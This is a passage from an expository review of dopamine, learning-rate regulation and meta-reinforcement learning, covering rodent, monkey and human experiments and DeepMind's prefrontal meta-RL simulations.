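The second study, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), gave mice a tone followed by sucrose about once a minute or once every ten minutes. Mice trained at one-minute intervals needed 94 trials on average to learn, while those trained at ten-minute intervals needed 8.8, so both took roughly an hour and a half of training. For gaps between 30 seconds and 10 minutes, learning per reward was proportional to the time since the last reward, so giving a tenth as many rewards over the same period did not change how long learning took. Mice given only six closely spaced trials a day still learned slowly, which rules out the simplest explanation, that each reward counts for more when there are fewer per day. The proportionality did not hold for gaps of an hour, where it would have meant learning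 after 1.3 trials but mice took 3.6.

In the retrospective model this proportionality arises because the animal multiplies the backward association by the ratio of rewards to tones, and has to measure both over the same stretch of time. In ordinary temporal-difference models the learning rate is a free parameter, and the proportionality is not predicted. When Burke and colleagues scaled the learning rate in such a model to match their rule, it fitted the mice's behaviour better, but still less well than the retrospective model did. Their result therefore counts most strongly against the usual assumption about learning rates. It is weaker evidence about whether dopamine carries an error, because how the brain sets its learning rates is a separate question.

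Other findings suggest that dopamine also signals errors that aren't about reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved, and found that it tracked prediction errors there too. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that had to choose between two actions according to a sound. In the rearmost part of the striatum, dopamine reflected how unexpected the mouse's own movement was after that sound, regardless of any reward the movement brought. Such a signal strengthens whatever the animal usually does in a situation. It cannot by itself teach the animal to seek reward, but it can turn a choice the animal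 has already learned through reward into a habit.

Defenders of the original account have conceded some points. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) calls that account "probably too simple", and Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to either greatly improve the temporal-difference framework or abandon it. Most researchers in the debate still see a strong case that dopamine helps animals learn from a mismatch between what they expect and what happens, but the case that the mismatch always concerns reward is now weak. Evolution may have built a more general learning system, in which reward is one of several things to predict.

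### Where does the reward come from?

The temporal-difference formula does not determine the reward $r$, so it works equally well for a learner that finds sugar rewarding and one that finds gravel rewarding. The retrospective model also assumes that some events matter to the animal before it has learned anything, without explaining which ones. Jeong and colleagues' mice licked eagerly from the first drop of sucrose because sugar is innately rewarding to mice.

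Schultz connects reward to evolution through survival, because animals that get the best food and drink are more likely to live long enough to reproduce. But dopamine neurons respond to what Schultz calls subjective value, not to the physical amount of reward, let alone its effect on reproduction. His monkeys preferred the riskier of two gambles with the same average amount of juice, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it. Schultz also explicitly excludes addictive drugs from the rewards that serve fitness.

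Would an animal do better if fitness itself were its reward? Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto examined this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They defined the best reward function as the one whose learner ends up fittest on average:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h_r)]$$

Here $h_r$ is the whole life of an agent that learns from reward function $r$, $F$ is the fitness of that life, and the average is over the environments the agent might be born into. They searched through many reward functions by computer and simulated agents learning from each one, rather than simulating evolution.

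In one world, an agent's fitness was the amount of time it spent not hungry. Food and water were in different corners, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but the best reward functions still treated being hungry and thirsty as worse than being only hungry. An agent with such a reward learned to drink sooner than one that had to discover from occasional meals that water made eating possible. In another world, boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward functions made opening boxes rewarding from the start, so the agents had already learned to open them when the food appeared. These rewards helped because the agents had short lives and simple learning rules. A learner with unlimited time and experience might not need them.

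Evolution supplies a learning rule, which determines how an error changes the animal, and a reward function, which determines $r$. But it selects for fitness, $F$, which does not appear in $\delta$. A mouse that collected a lot of reward but never bred would leave no copies of its reward function. Reward and fitness can also diverge within a single life. Mice will repeatedly poke their noses into a hole when the only effect is that light switches on their dopamine neurons. They are succeeding by the standard of the learning rule, although they gain neither food nor offspring.

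Selection keeps the two roughly in line only while learning affects who reproduces. David Ackley and Michael Littman showed this in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), a simulation with no specified fitness function. Agents in a world of plants and predators reproduced if they gathered enough energy, and died if they starved or were eaten. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The action network selected its behavior and changed with experience. The evaluation network scored how good its situation was and stayed fixed for life. Whenever the score rose from one moment to the next, the agent became more likely to repeat what it had just done.

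Populations that could both learn and evolve generally survived longer than those that could do only one. In a very long run, selection at first preserved the genes that made agents judge plants to be good, because agents used that judgement to learn to approach plants. Once approaching plants became innate, as in the Baldwin effect, selection preserved the genes for that behaviour instead, and mutations began to accumulate in the genes for the judgement.

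## Does the brain adjust its own learning rate?

The temporal-difference rule takes both the reward and the learning rate as given. The learning rate was constant in the examples so far, but it probably varies in animals, since Burke and colleagues found that mice learned more from each reward when rewards came further apart. Varying the rate is useful because no single rate works well in every situation.

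### Noise and change

Suppose a bird expects 5 worms per visit from each of two fields. Over six visits, both fields yield the same numbers of worms, but in a different order. In the noisy field, the yield varies by chance around a constant average of 5. In the changing field, the average is 3 for three visits and then rises to 7. After each visit, the bird corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error.

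| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noisy field: worms found** | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Estimate if α = 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Estimate if α = 0.8 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| **Changing field: worms found** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Estimate if α = 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Estimate if α = 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

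In the noisy field, the slow learner stays within about 0.2 worms of the true average, while the fast learner is always off by more than 1 worm because it keeps reacting to chance variation. In the changing field, the fast learner has caught up by the last visit, while the slow learner is still almost 2 worms short.

The bird sees only the worms, so a yield of 7 after several 3s could be luck or a lasting improvement. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) gives the example of a slow drive to work. If a broken-down lorry caused the delay, the driver should take the same route tomorrow, but if roadworks have started, it may be better to try another.

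In 2005 Angela Yu and Peter Dayan built a theory around the distinction between expected and unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is unpredictability the learner already knows about, such as the roll of a fair die, and more observation does not remove it. Unexpected uncertainty arises when outcomes suggest that the world has changed, and more observation can reduce it. A learner should learn more slowly when expected uncertainty is high and faster when unexpected uncertainty is high.

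### Doya's four settings

Three years earlier, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya had proposed that the brain uses neuromodulators to control its own learning. A few small clusters of neurons send each of these chemicals to large parts of the brain, which makes them suitable for broadcasting a general setting. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a teaching text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, sets out the scheme. Dopamine carries the prediction error. Serotonin sets the discount factor γ, so that with γ at 0.9 an animal looks about 10 steps ahead, and at 0.99 about 100. Acetylcholine sets the learning rate α. Noradrenaline sets the randomness of choice, through a number β in the usual formula for the probability of choosing action $a$:

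$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

$Q(a)$ is the value of the action, and the sum runs over all available actions. If one field has a value of 2 and another a value of 1, a bird picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5. A low β suits an animal that still needs to explore.

Dopamine's role has the most evidence behind it, despite the dispute over retrospective learning, while serotonin's proposed role has needed revision. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018), in *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, activated serotonin neurons while mice waited for food. The mice waited longer before giving up if food came on 75% of trials, but not if it came on 50% or 25%. A change in the discount factor does not easily explain this difference. Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021), in *Serotonergic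 modulation of cognitive computations*, conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. On this view, more serotonin goes with slower learning, more exploration and longer foresight, so one chemical affects three settings that Doya had originally assigned to three separate chemicals. However, Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018), in *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, found that stimulating serotonin neurons could make mice learn faster, at least after long gaps between trials.

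The evidence on noradrenaline is mixed. Some researchers think that short bursts of activity in noradrenaline neurons help an animal choose the best option it knows and that sustained activity makes it explore, which roughly fits Doya's scheme. Yu and Dayan instead proposed that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty and acetylcholine expected uncertainty, in which case both would affect the learning rate. Much of the human evidence comes from pupils, which widen when noradrenaline neurons are active. Pulcu and Browning note that pupils are wider in volatile periods but also respond to surprise alone. The evidence therefore supports Doya's general idea, that neuromodulators tune learning, better than his assignment of one role to each neuromodulator.

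### Evidence that learning rates change

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct each time. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the participants did the volatile phase first. In both groups, participants' choices implied a higher learning rate in the volatile phase.

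The researchers compared the participants with an ideal Bayesian learner, a model that estimated the odds, how fast they were changing (their volatility), and how likely that rate of change was to last. Fifteen trials after the first switch, the model's estimates did not yet show clearly whether anything had changed. After another 25 trials, its estimate of the new odds had little uncertainty, but it gave them a lower chance of lasting, so its estimates would change faster after the next switch. Its average learning rates were close to the participants' own. It predicted 87% of their choices, while simpler models with learning rates fitted to each person predicted 85% or 86%. In a separate scanning experiment, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, correlated with the model's estimate of volatility when people saw each outcome.

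Behrens and colleagues varied how often the odds changed, but did not separately vary the noise. Pulcu and Browning varied both in a study of 70 people. Participants learned faster when the world was more volatile but, unlike an ideal learner, did not consistently learn more slowly when it was noisier. When Pulcu and Browning made the ideal learner's estimates of uncertainty coarser, it behaved much more like the participants. People may therefore try to allow for noise but often mistake it for change.

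A drug study provides causal evidence that brain chemistry affects this adjustment. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* (Cook and colleagues, 2019) compared methylphenidate with a placebo in 102 people. In the volatile phases of the task, the odds changed every 10 to 30 trials. The drug widened the gap between people's learning rates in volatile and stable phases, but only when they learned from their own experience, not when they had to infer values. Methylphenidate raises both dopamine and noradrenaline by blocking their removal, so the study cannot show which of the two was responsible.

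Research on mice gives a more detailed account of how such an adjustment could work. In *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2022) let 48 thirsty mice choose between two spouts whose odds of giving water changed without warning. If the odds went from, say, 90% on the left and 10% on the right to the reverse, the mice soon changed sides. They took longer if the left spout had been at 50%, even though the new odds were the same.

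A model with constant learning rates could not reproduce this difference. Grossman and colleagues added a running average of the size of recent errors, a measure of expected uncertainty. When a missing reward produces an error larger than this average, the model learns faster from it. Suppose a mouse knows the odds exactly and a reward counts as 1. At a 90% spout, nine visits in ten produce an error of 0.1 and the tenth produces an error of −0.9, so the average size is 0.18. The error from a missing reward exceeds that average by 0.72. At a 50% spout, every error has a size of 0.5, so a missing reward produces an error no larger than average and the model does not learn faster from it.

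The researchers recorded 66 serotonin neurons in four of the mice, and the firing of 35 followed the model's expected uncertainty. When they temporarily inhibited serotonin neurons, the mice's learning changed as the model predicted it would if they could no longer adjust their learning rate. This is good evidence that serotonin helps adjust the learning rate, though serotonin neurons probably do other things too. Grossman and Cohen also contributed to a rival account, *Serotonin predictively encodes value* (Harkin et al.), which proposes that these neurons signal expected future reward and that uncertainty explains only some of their activity.

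The newest evidence on acetylcholine comes from the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. In *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning*, Zhang, Costa and colleagues (2025) tested 22 rats on several tasks. In the first, one odour meant that water was available and another meant that it was not. After about 21 trials, acetylcholine began to dip briefly whenever a rat smelled either odour. Dopamine responses to the two odours diverged after about 54 trials and the acetylcholine dips after about 96, but the rats chose reliably only after about 248. The size of the dips helped to predict how much a rat's dopamine response to an odour would change after a reward. When the researchers swapped the odours' meanings, the dips to the formerly rewarded odour persisted even after the rats had learned the new rule, so the dips did not simply track value.

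Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dips signal how much a cue matters, and so how fast to learn about it. This supports a link between acetylcholine and the learning rate, but the rate here is specific to each cue, whereas Doya's scheme has a single rate for the whole brain. The main evidence is also correlational, because the researchers recorded acetylcholine without altering it.

### Is dopamine the error or the learning rate?

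In the standard formula, the brain multiplies an error by a learning rate. Dopamine could carry the error, the rate or their product, and two recent studies disagree about which.

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine sets the learning rate. They gave untrained mice sweetened water one second after a tone ended. The water came whatever a mouse did, but a mouse that started licking early could collect it sooner. In their model, the mouse improves its policy directly, according to how well each attempt went, without first learning values.

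Suppose an attempt goes slightly worse than expected, with an error of −0.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the mouse's tendency to repeat what it did falls by 0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the rate, the tendency falls by 0.04. If extra dopamine instead adds 0.5 to the error, the error becomes 0.3 and the tendency rises by 0.03.

According to the model, trials when the mouse licked early tended to go slightly worse than it expected, and trials when it didn't tended to go slightly better. Coddington and colleagues used light to roughly double the natural dopamine response to the water. Five mice received this boost only on trials when they had licked early, and they ended up licking early less than untreated mice. Six received it only on trials when they had not licked early, and they ended up licking early more than untreated mice. If dopamine simply reinforced whatever the mouse had just done,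 the first group should have licked early more and the second group less.

However, much stronger and longer stimulation after early licking increased early licking in mice, as an error signal would. Stimulation of that strength is common in the field, so some of the older evidence that dopamine acts as an error signal, perhaps including Steinberg's blocking experiment, may reflect unnaturally large doses of dopamine.

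*Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople, 2024) reached a different conclusion with trained rats. A tone indicated how much water was on offer, and the offers shifted without warning between poor, rich and mixed periods. Rats began a new trial sooner when recent offers had been good, so their starting times showed how much water they expected. Across 347 rats, expectations changed faster in the first ten trials of a mixed period than in the last ten. The researchers also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of 14 rats and found that it grew with the size of the prediction error. But the same error produced no more dopamine when the rats were learning fast than when they were learning slowly.

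Mah and colleagues suggest that experience explains the disagreement. Their rats knew the task and only had to work out which period they were in, whereas Coddington's mice were still learning what the tone meant. This is plausible, but the studies also used different methods. Coddington and colleagues changed dopamine in small groups of mice and looked at what the animals learned, while Mah and colleagues only measured it. Their result is therefore good evidence that something else sets the learning rate in trained rats, but it does not show what extra dopamine would have done. Repeating the gentle stimulation in trained animals would help to resolve the disagreement.

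### Regulating learning or evaluating it

An animal that adjusts its own learning rate may be more of an agent than one that always learns at the same rate, depending on how the adjustment works. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off without estimating how well it is controlling the temperature. A system that evaluates its own learning would represent how well its current method is working and could change the method for that reason. *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control* (Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between monitoring one's own thinking and regulating it.

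Grossman's model adjusts how fast the mouse learns from missing rewards based on the size of recent errors, but it includes no measure of whether the adjustment helped. Mah's rats seem to have used a more sophisticated method. Their learning rate rose when new offers changed what they apparently believed about the current period, rather than just following the size of the last error. But those beliefs were still about the water rather than how well the rats were learning.

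Behrens's ideal learner tracks how reliable its own estimates are. But people can match its average learning rates without making the same calculations, and the coarse estimates in Pulcu and Browning's study suggest that people use a rougher method.

People can judge their own performance. Ershadmanesh and colleagues had 30 people make choices and rate their confidence in them after taking a placebo or one of two drugs. Propranolol, which weakens the effects of noradrenaline, seemed to make confidence a poorer guide to accuracy, though an earlier study had found the opposite. L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, changed how people's confidence related to their use of model-based and model-free choice. But participants rated their confidence only in single choices. To show that people evaluate their learning, an experiment would have to test whether they notice that a way of learning is failing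 and change it as a result.

The data so far support the idea that the brain regulates its own learning rate, and in rats this regulation can draw on knowledge of the task. This partly meets the test of changing methods when circumstances change. But a rat that learns faster about water still has the same goal, which is to get water. The experiments also don't show where this ability came from. It may have evolved, or the animal may have acquired it through experience, as did an artificial network that learned faster in volatile periods of Behrens's task even with its weights fixed.

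## Can the prefrontal cortex learn its own learning algorithm?

The artificial network that learned faster in volatile periods comes from a theory about the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that helps animals plan and keep information in mind. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that the dopamine system slowly trains this region to become a second learning system, which learns faster and by a different method. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, had first developed the idea for artificial agents.

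### Two systems for one job

Recordings from monkeys show that prefrontal neurons reflect the expected value of actions and objects, the animal's recent choices and the rewards that followed. Their activity also seems to convert that history into values, and the values into the next choice. This amounts to a complete reinforcement-learning procedure. But in the standard account, dopamine already drives this kind of learning by changing synapses in the striatum. The prefrontal cortex appears to do the same kind of learning through its activity, and it is not obvious why a brain would need both.

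One earlier suggestion was that dopamine is responsible for model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex for model-based learning. However, dopamine responses sometimes reflect knowledge of how a task works, which a purely model-free system should not have.

Wang and colleagues suggest instead that one system builds the other. Their theory has three premises. The first is that the prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the striatum and thalamus it connects to. This network receives information about what the animal perceives, what it has just done and what reward followed, and it produces actions and estimates of value. The second is that dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which adjusts the network's connections by a model-free procedure. The third is that animals face a series of related tasks.

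Other researchers had already proposed each of these. Wang and colleagues added evidence from simulations that the three together are enough to produce meta-reinforcement learning.

### Learning with frozen weights

The theory's introductory example is the task that Jensen's network learned, a choice between two levers with unknown odds. Machine-learning researchers call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Members of the same team first reported the experiment in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). They trained a network on 20,000 bandits, each with new random odds and 100 pulls. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits. It still tried both levers and increasingly chose the better one.

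The network's weights did not change during a test, so whatever it had learned about a particular bandit must have been in its activity. That activity also depended on information about each reward, since a network without the input reporting its last reward performed at chance.

A single unit is enough to show how activity can do the work of a learning rule. Suppose that after each pull of the left lever, the unit's activity $h$ is 80% of what it was before plus 20% of the latest reward $r$:

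$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,r_t$$

The weights, 0.8 and 0.2, never change. But rearranging the equation gives

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + 0.2\,(r_t - h_{t-1})$$

which corrects an estimate by a fraction of the error, with a learning rate of 0.2. If $h$ starts at 0.5 and the lever pays 1 twice in a row, $h$ rises to 0.6 and then to 0.68. A fixed weight in the outer loop has become the learning rate of the inner loop.

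The units in these studies were more flexible. Each had gates that controlled how much old activity to keep and how much new input to admit. Because the gates depended on the network's current activity, the 0.8 and 0.2 could in effect vary from moment to moment, and a network with fixed weights could still adjust how fast it learned. A trained network's learning rule need not be as simple as the equation above. When the researchers fitted a standard error-correcting rule to one network's choices, the fit improved if they allowed for occasional choices that the rule could not explain.

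With the learned procedure, the networks lost less reward to wrong choices on average than two widely used bandit algorithms did, though more than the mathematically optimal method. That average covers only the best five of 100 training configurations, so it shows what this kind of training can achieve but not how well it usually works.

The principle was already known. By 1990, researchers had reported networks that could learn with fixed weights, and in 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks to learn new tasks by giving them the correct answer to each previous step. Wang's team replaced the correct answers with rewards. Yan Duan and colleagues independently published a very similar method at about the same time.

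### An algorithm fitted to its tasks

The inner algorithm depends on the tasks that produced it. In one version of the bandit problem, the two levers' odds always added up to 100%, so if one lever paid 75% of the time, the other paid 25%. A network trained on such pairs found the better lever sooner, because each pull gave it information about both. The same training was a handicap when the levers were unrelated, because the network had in effect learned to assume that their odds were linked.

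Networks can also learn to give up immediate reward for information. In another task from the 2016 paper, nine levers gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and an eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1. The exact reward from the eleventh lever showed which one gave 5. With five pulls, a player who tries the other levers one by one until finding the 5 can expect a total of 11. A player who pulls the eleventh lever first gets only 0.55 on average from that pull but then gets 5 four times, for an expected total of 20.55. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh lever first, although any other lever would have given a higher expected reward on that pull.

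The 2018 paper uses six simulations to connect this kind of learning with results from neuroscience. The first concerns the puzzling prefrontal recordings. Monkeys chose between two targets that sometimes gave juice, and the longer a target went unchosen, the more likely it was to give juice. A target with a 10% chance of giving juice on consecutive choices had a 47% chance after going unchosen for five trials. The monkeys followed a good strategy, choosing each target roughly in proportion to the juice it yielded. The network did the same, even for odds that the researchers had kept out of its training. Its units carried the same information as the monkeys' prefrontal neurons, including the last choice, the last reward and the current values. The theory thus explains why the prefrontal cortex carries this information and how it might have come to do so.

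The second simulation used a task with stable and volatile phases that Behrens and colleagues had given to people. The researchers first trained the network on bandits whose volatility changed, as a stand-in for the experience people bring to a laboratory. With its weights frozen, the network then learned faster in volatile periods. About 37% of its units tracked volatility. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most strongly, the network learned more slowly, so those units helped set the learning rate.

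The outer learning rate in this simulation was 0.00005, while the inner rates that the researchers inferred from the trained network's choices were orders of magnitude larger. The comparison is a little loose, because the outer rate scales changes in weights and the inner rate scales changes in a value estimate. Still, it shows that slow outer learning can produce fast inner learning. The simulation also offers an alternative to theories that give the brain a special mechanism for adjusting its learning rate, since here the adjustment arose from general training on suitable tasks.

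### Harlow's monkeys

*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) gives the figures for Harlow's experiment, in which monkeys learned to pick the rewarded object after a single guess. The monkeys worked through 344 pairs of objects. Their accuracy on the second trial with each pair rose from 52%, barely better than chance, on the first eight pairs to more than 90% on the last 112.

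The fifth simulation turned this into a task on a virtual screen. A network received the image on the screen and could turn its view left or right. It had to look at a central cross and then at one of two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always earned a reward and the other a penalty. After six trials, two new pictures appeared. A fully trained network was then tested with frozen weights on pictures it had never seen. It guessed on the first trial and was almost always right from the second on, like the experienced monkeys.

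Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curve, which closely resembles the monkeys', averages just those 14. Training took about 100,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task, far more than the monkeys' 344 problems, but the networks also had to learn to see, to turn and to keep facing the screen, which the monkeys could already do. The curves therefore match in shape, but the simulation does not show how much experience a brain would need.

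Other experiments with monkeys support the premise about related tasks. In one that Medin describes, monkeys that had spent 2,000 trials on the same six problems learned new ones no better than monkeys without that training. But variety in the objects may matter less than variety in which object is rewarded. Monkeys that saw only four objects, in every combination and with the rewarded object often changing, later solved new problems very well.

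The simulation fits monkeys' memory less well. Later researchers found that monkeys could remember which object was correct almost perfectly for at least 24 hours after only six trials. Harlow had doubted that his animals would remember the individual pairs by the end, because he thought they had acquired a general ability instead of hundreds of separate habits. The simulated network would have treated a familiar pair as new, because its weights were frozen and the researchers reset its activity before every new pair. Monkeys must therefore store something lasting about each pair as well as learn how to learn. Wang and colleagues leave open how their mechanism would work with episodic memory, the memory for particular events.

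Medin also doubted that the monkeys had grasped an abstract rule. He thought they could have improved by generalising from the feedback that expected rewards gave them on earlier problems. The simulation does not settle this, because it shows only that a network's activity can implement the strategy, not whether monkeys arrive at it in the same way.

### Model-free training, model-based behaviour

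Two of the simulations deal with the knowledge that dopamine signals seem to reflect. The third simulation is based on an experiment in which a monkey had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. One side was rewarded with juice and the other wasn't, and the two occasionally swapped without warning. Suppose left has been the rewarded side, so its value is 1 and the value of right is 0. After a swap, the monkey looks left and gets nothing. A simple model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the value of left to 0.5 but leaves right at 0, because the monkey hasn't looked right since the swap. But the next time the right target appeared, the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded as if right was now the rewarded side.

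The trained network reproduced this effect. Its activity fell into two patterns, one for "left is rewarded" and one for "right is rewarded", and a single surprising outcome switched it from one to the other. The network also supplies the expected value used to compute the prediction error, so the error reflected the inference. However, the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded less strongly to an inferred change than to one the monkeys had experienced, a difference the network did not show. If the explanation is right, dopamine trains the inner learner, and what the inner learner knows affects later dopamine signals.

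The fourth simulation used the two-step task, which psychologists designed to distinguish model-free from model-based behaviour. Each trial starts with a choice between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state 1 80% of the time and to state 2 otherwise, while B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose an animal chooses A, ends up in state 2 and gets a reward. A model-free learner strengthens A, because A came before the reward. A model-based learner reasons that state 2 is probably the good one and that B is the better way to reach it. If state 2 is indeed paying 90%, then B has a 74% chance of reward (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and A only 26%. The two kinds of learner therefore tend to differ on the next trial:

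| What happened after the last choice | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state, reward | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
| Usual state, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual state, reward | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Unusual state, no reward | Switches | Repeats the choice |

With its weights frozen, the network behaved in a model-based way, although a model-free procedure had trained it. Its prediction errors also closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to the features unique to model-free errors. People in the original study showed a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior, so the network was more purely model-based than the humans it was supposed to resemble.

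This is the theory's most important result for the question of whose goals a learning brain pursues, because it suggests that an inner learner can differ in kind, not only in speed, from the process that made it. If a model-free procedure can produce a system that works out the consequences of its actions, that system may represent outcomes and act to bring them about. It would then pass the first test of agency, even though its trainer does not.

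The two-step task alone cannot establish this, however. A network could work out which state is currently good and then follow a stored habit for each case, such as "choose B when state 2 is good", which takes some knowledge of the task but no looking ahead. In 2016, Wang and colleagues suspected that their own network worked in roughly this way. By 2018 they had ruled out one simpler explanation, but not this one.

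They therefore devised a harder test, a maze of 32 states with a fixed layout. The rewards moved to new places in every episode. The network saw where they were, had to wait five steps, and then made five moves. The rewards could be arranged in more than a billion ways, so the network could not have memorised an answer for each. It did nearly as well as possible, and better than a simulated agent that always took the shortest route to the largest reward. Its predictions of future reward also improved during the wait, as they should if it was calculating during that time.

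This is much better evidence of planning than the two-step result, although the detailed analysis covers only one trained network, and the method that network used is still unclear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, a later review by Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), says that this sort of planning in systems with model-free training "deserves further investigation".

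### Dopamine as information

The sixth simulation reinterprets experiments in which researchers control dopamine directly. In the original study, rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that gave a large reward either 50% or 12.5% of the time. When the experimenters blocked dopamine as one lever's reward arrived, the rats began to choose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine as the risky lever gave no reward, the rats chose it more often. On the standard account, the false signal changed the rats' synapses.

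To simulate this, Wang and colleagues changed their design so that the part of the network that chose actions received the prediction error as an input, in place of the reward. Dopamine then changed the weights during training and also gave the network moment-to-moment information about how well things were going. After training, the researchers froze the weights and altered the signal, for example by subtracting 4 when the risky lever delivered its reward of 4, or adding 1 when it delivered nothing. The network's preferences shifted much as the rats' had, though none of its weights had changed.

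So an experiment that changes an animal's choices by changing its dopamine doesn't necessarily show that dopamine altered any synapses. This makes much of the older evidence harder to interpret, possibly including Steinberg's blocking experiment. Wang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that a burst of dopamine lasting less than a minute could significantly change the strength of a synapse. There is a hint in the same direction in Medin's review, which was published long before the theory. In some experiments, a reward made monkeys less likely to choose the same object again, which makes sense if they can use reward as information but not if it automatically strengthens whatever they just did.

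The simulation also shows how the inner learner's aims can differ from what its training rewarded. The network increasingly chose a lever that gave no more reward than before, because a signal that had reliably accompanied success now accompanied that lever. Once the network's weights are frozen, reward reaches it only as one input among several, and it pursues reward only because training made its activity respond to that input in a certain way.

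### Predictions and simplifications

The theory makes testable predictions. If dopamine builds model-based control, disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal is first learning a task like the two-step should prevent that control from developing. If dopamine neurons get their information about a task from the prefrontal network, disabling that network should leave them signaling only simple model-free prediction errors. Within the prefrontal network, brief dopamine signals should change synapses slowly, over many tasks, rather than within seconds.

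Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves a lot out. They tried to reproduce the general pattern of each result and did not fit the model to the data in detail. Most of the simulations treat the whole prefrontal cortex as a single network, although different regions are associated with different parts of the process. For instance, volatility signals come from the anterior cingulate cortex, while the recordings behind the first simulation come from an area further to the side. The brain has similar loops for controlling movement, and Wang and colleagues can only suggest that these might not learn to learn because they may lack information about recent actions and rewards, or may not hold it for long enough.

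The network also learns everything from reward, whereas animals learn a lot about what leads to what without any reward. Botvinick and colleagues note that networks trained only on reward tend to acquire representations of little use outside the tasks they practised, and that engineers often add a second kind of training, such as predicting what will happen next. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds prediction to meta-reinforcement learning and reports better internal representations. Adding a predictor would also fit the evidence that dopamine signals errors about more than reward.

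Another gap is that the training procedure calculates how each weight contributed to the outcome, going back through as many as 300 steps of activity. Dopamine broadcasts a much cruder signal to very many synapses at once, so the simulations assume that the brain has the additional mechanism it would need to work out which synapses contributed.

For these reasons, the frozen-weights argument is conclusive about the artificial networks but shows only what is possible in a brain. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026), a preprint on rats, still describes the circuits and computations behind meta-learning as "poorly understood". Experimenters can't freeze all of an animal's synapses, but they can block synaptic changes in one region at different stages of training. If the theory is right, blocking these changes early should prevent the animal from learning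 how to learn, while blocking them late should leave its fast learning intact.

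## Do experiments on animals support the prefrontal proposal?

In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues blocked one kind of synaptic change in part of the mouse prefrontal cortex. Blocking it early in training slowed the mice's improvement from session to session, but doing so late in training had no detectable effect.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

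The mice licked a left or right spout to get water. On each trial, the apparatus had a 60% chance of loading the better spout with water and a 10% chance of loading the worse one (in some blocks, 52.5% and 17.5%). These probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Once loaded, a spout stayed loaded until the mouse licked it, so a neglected spout became increasingly likely to hold water. Over many sessions, the mice learned to favour the side that had given water more often in the last few trials.

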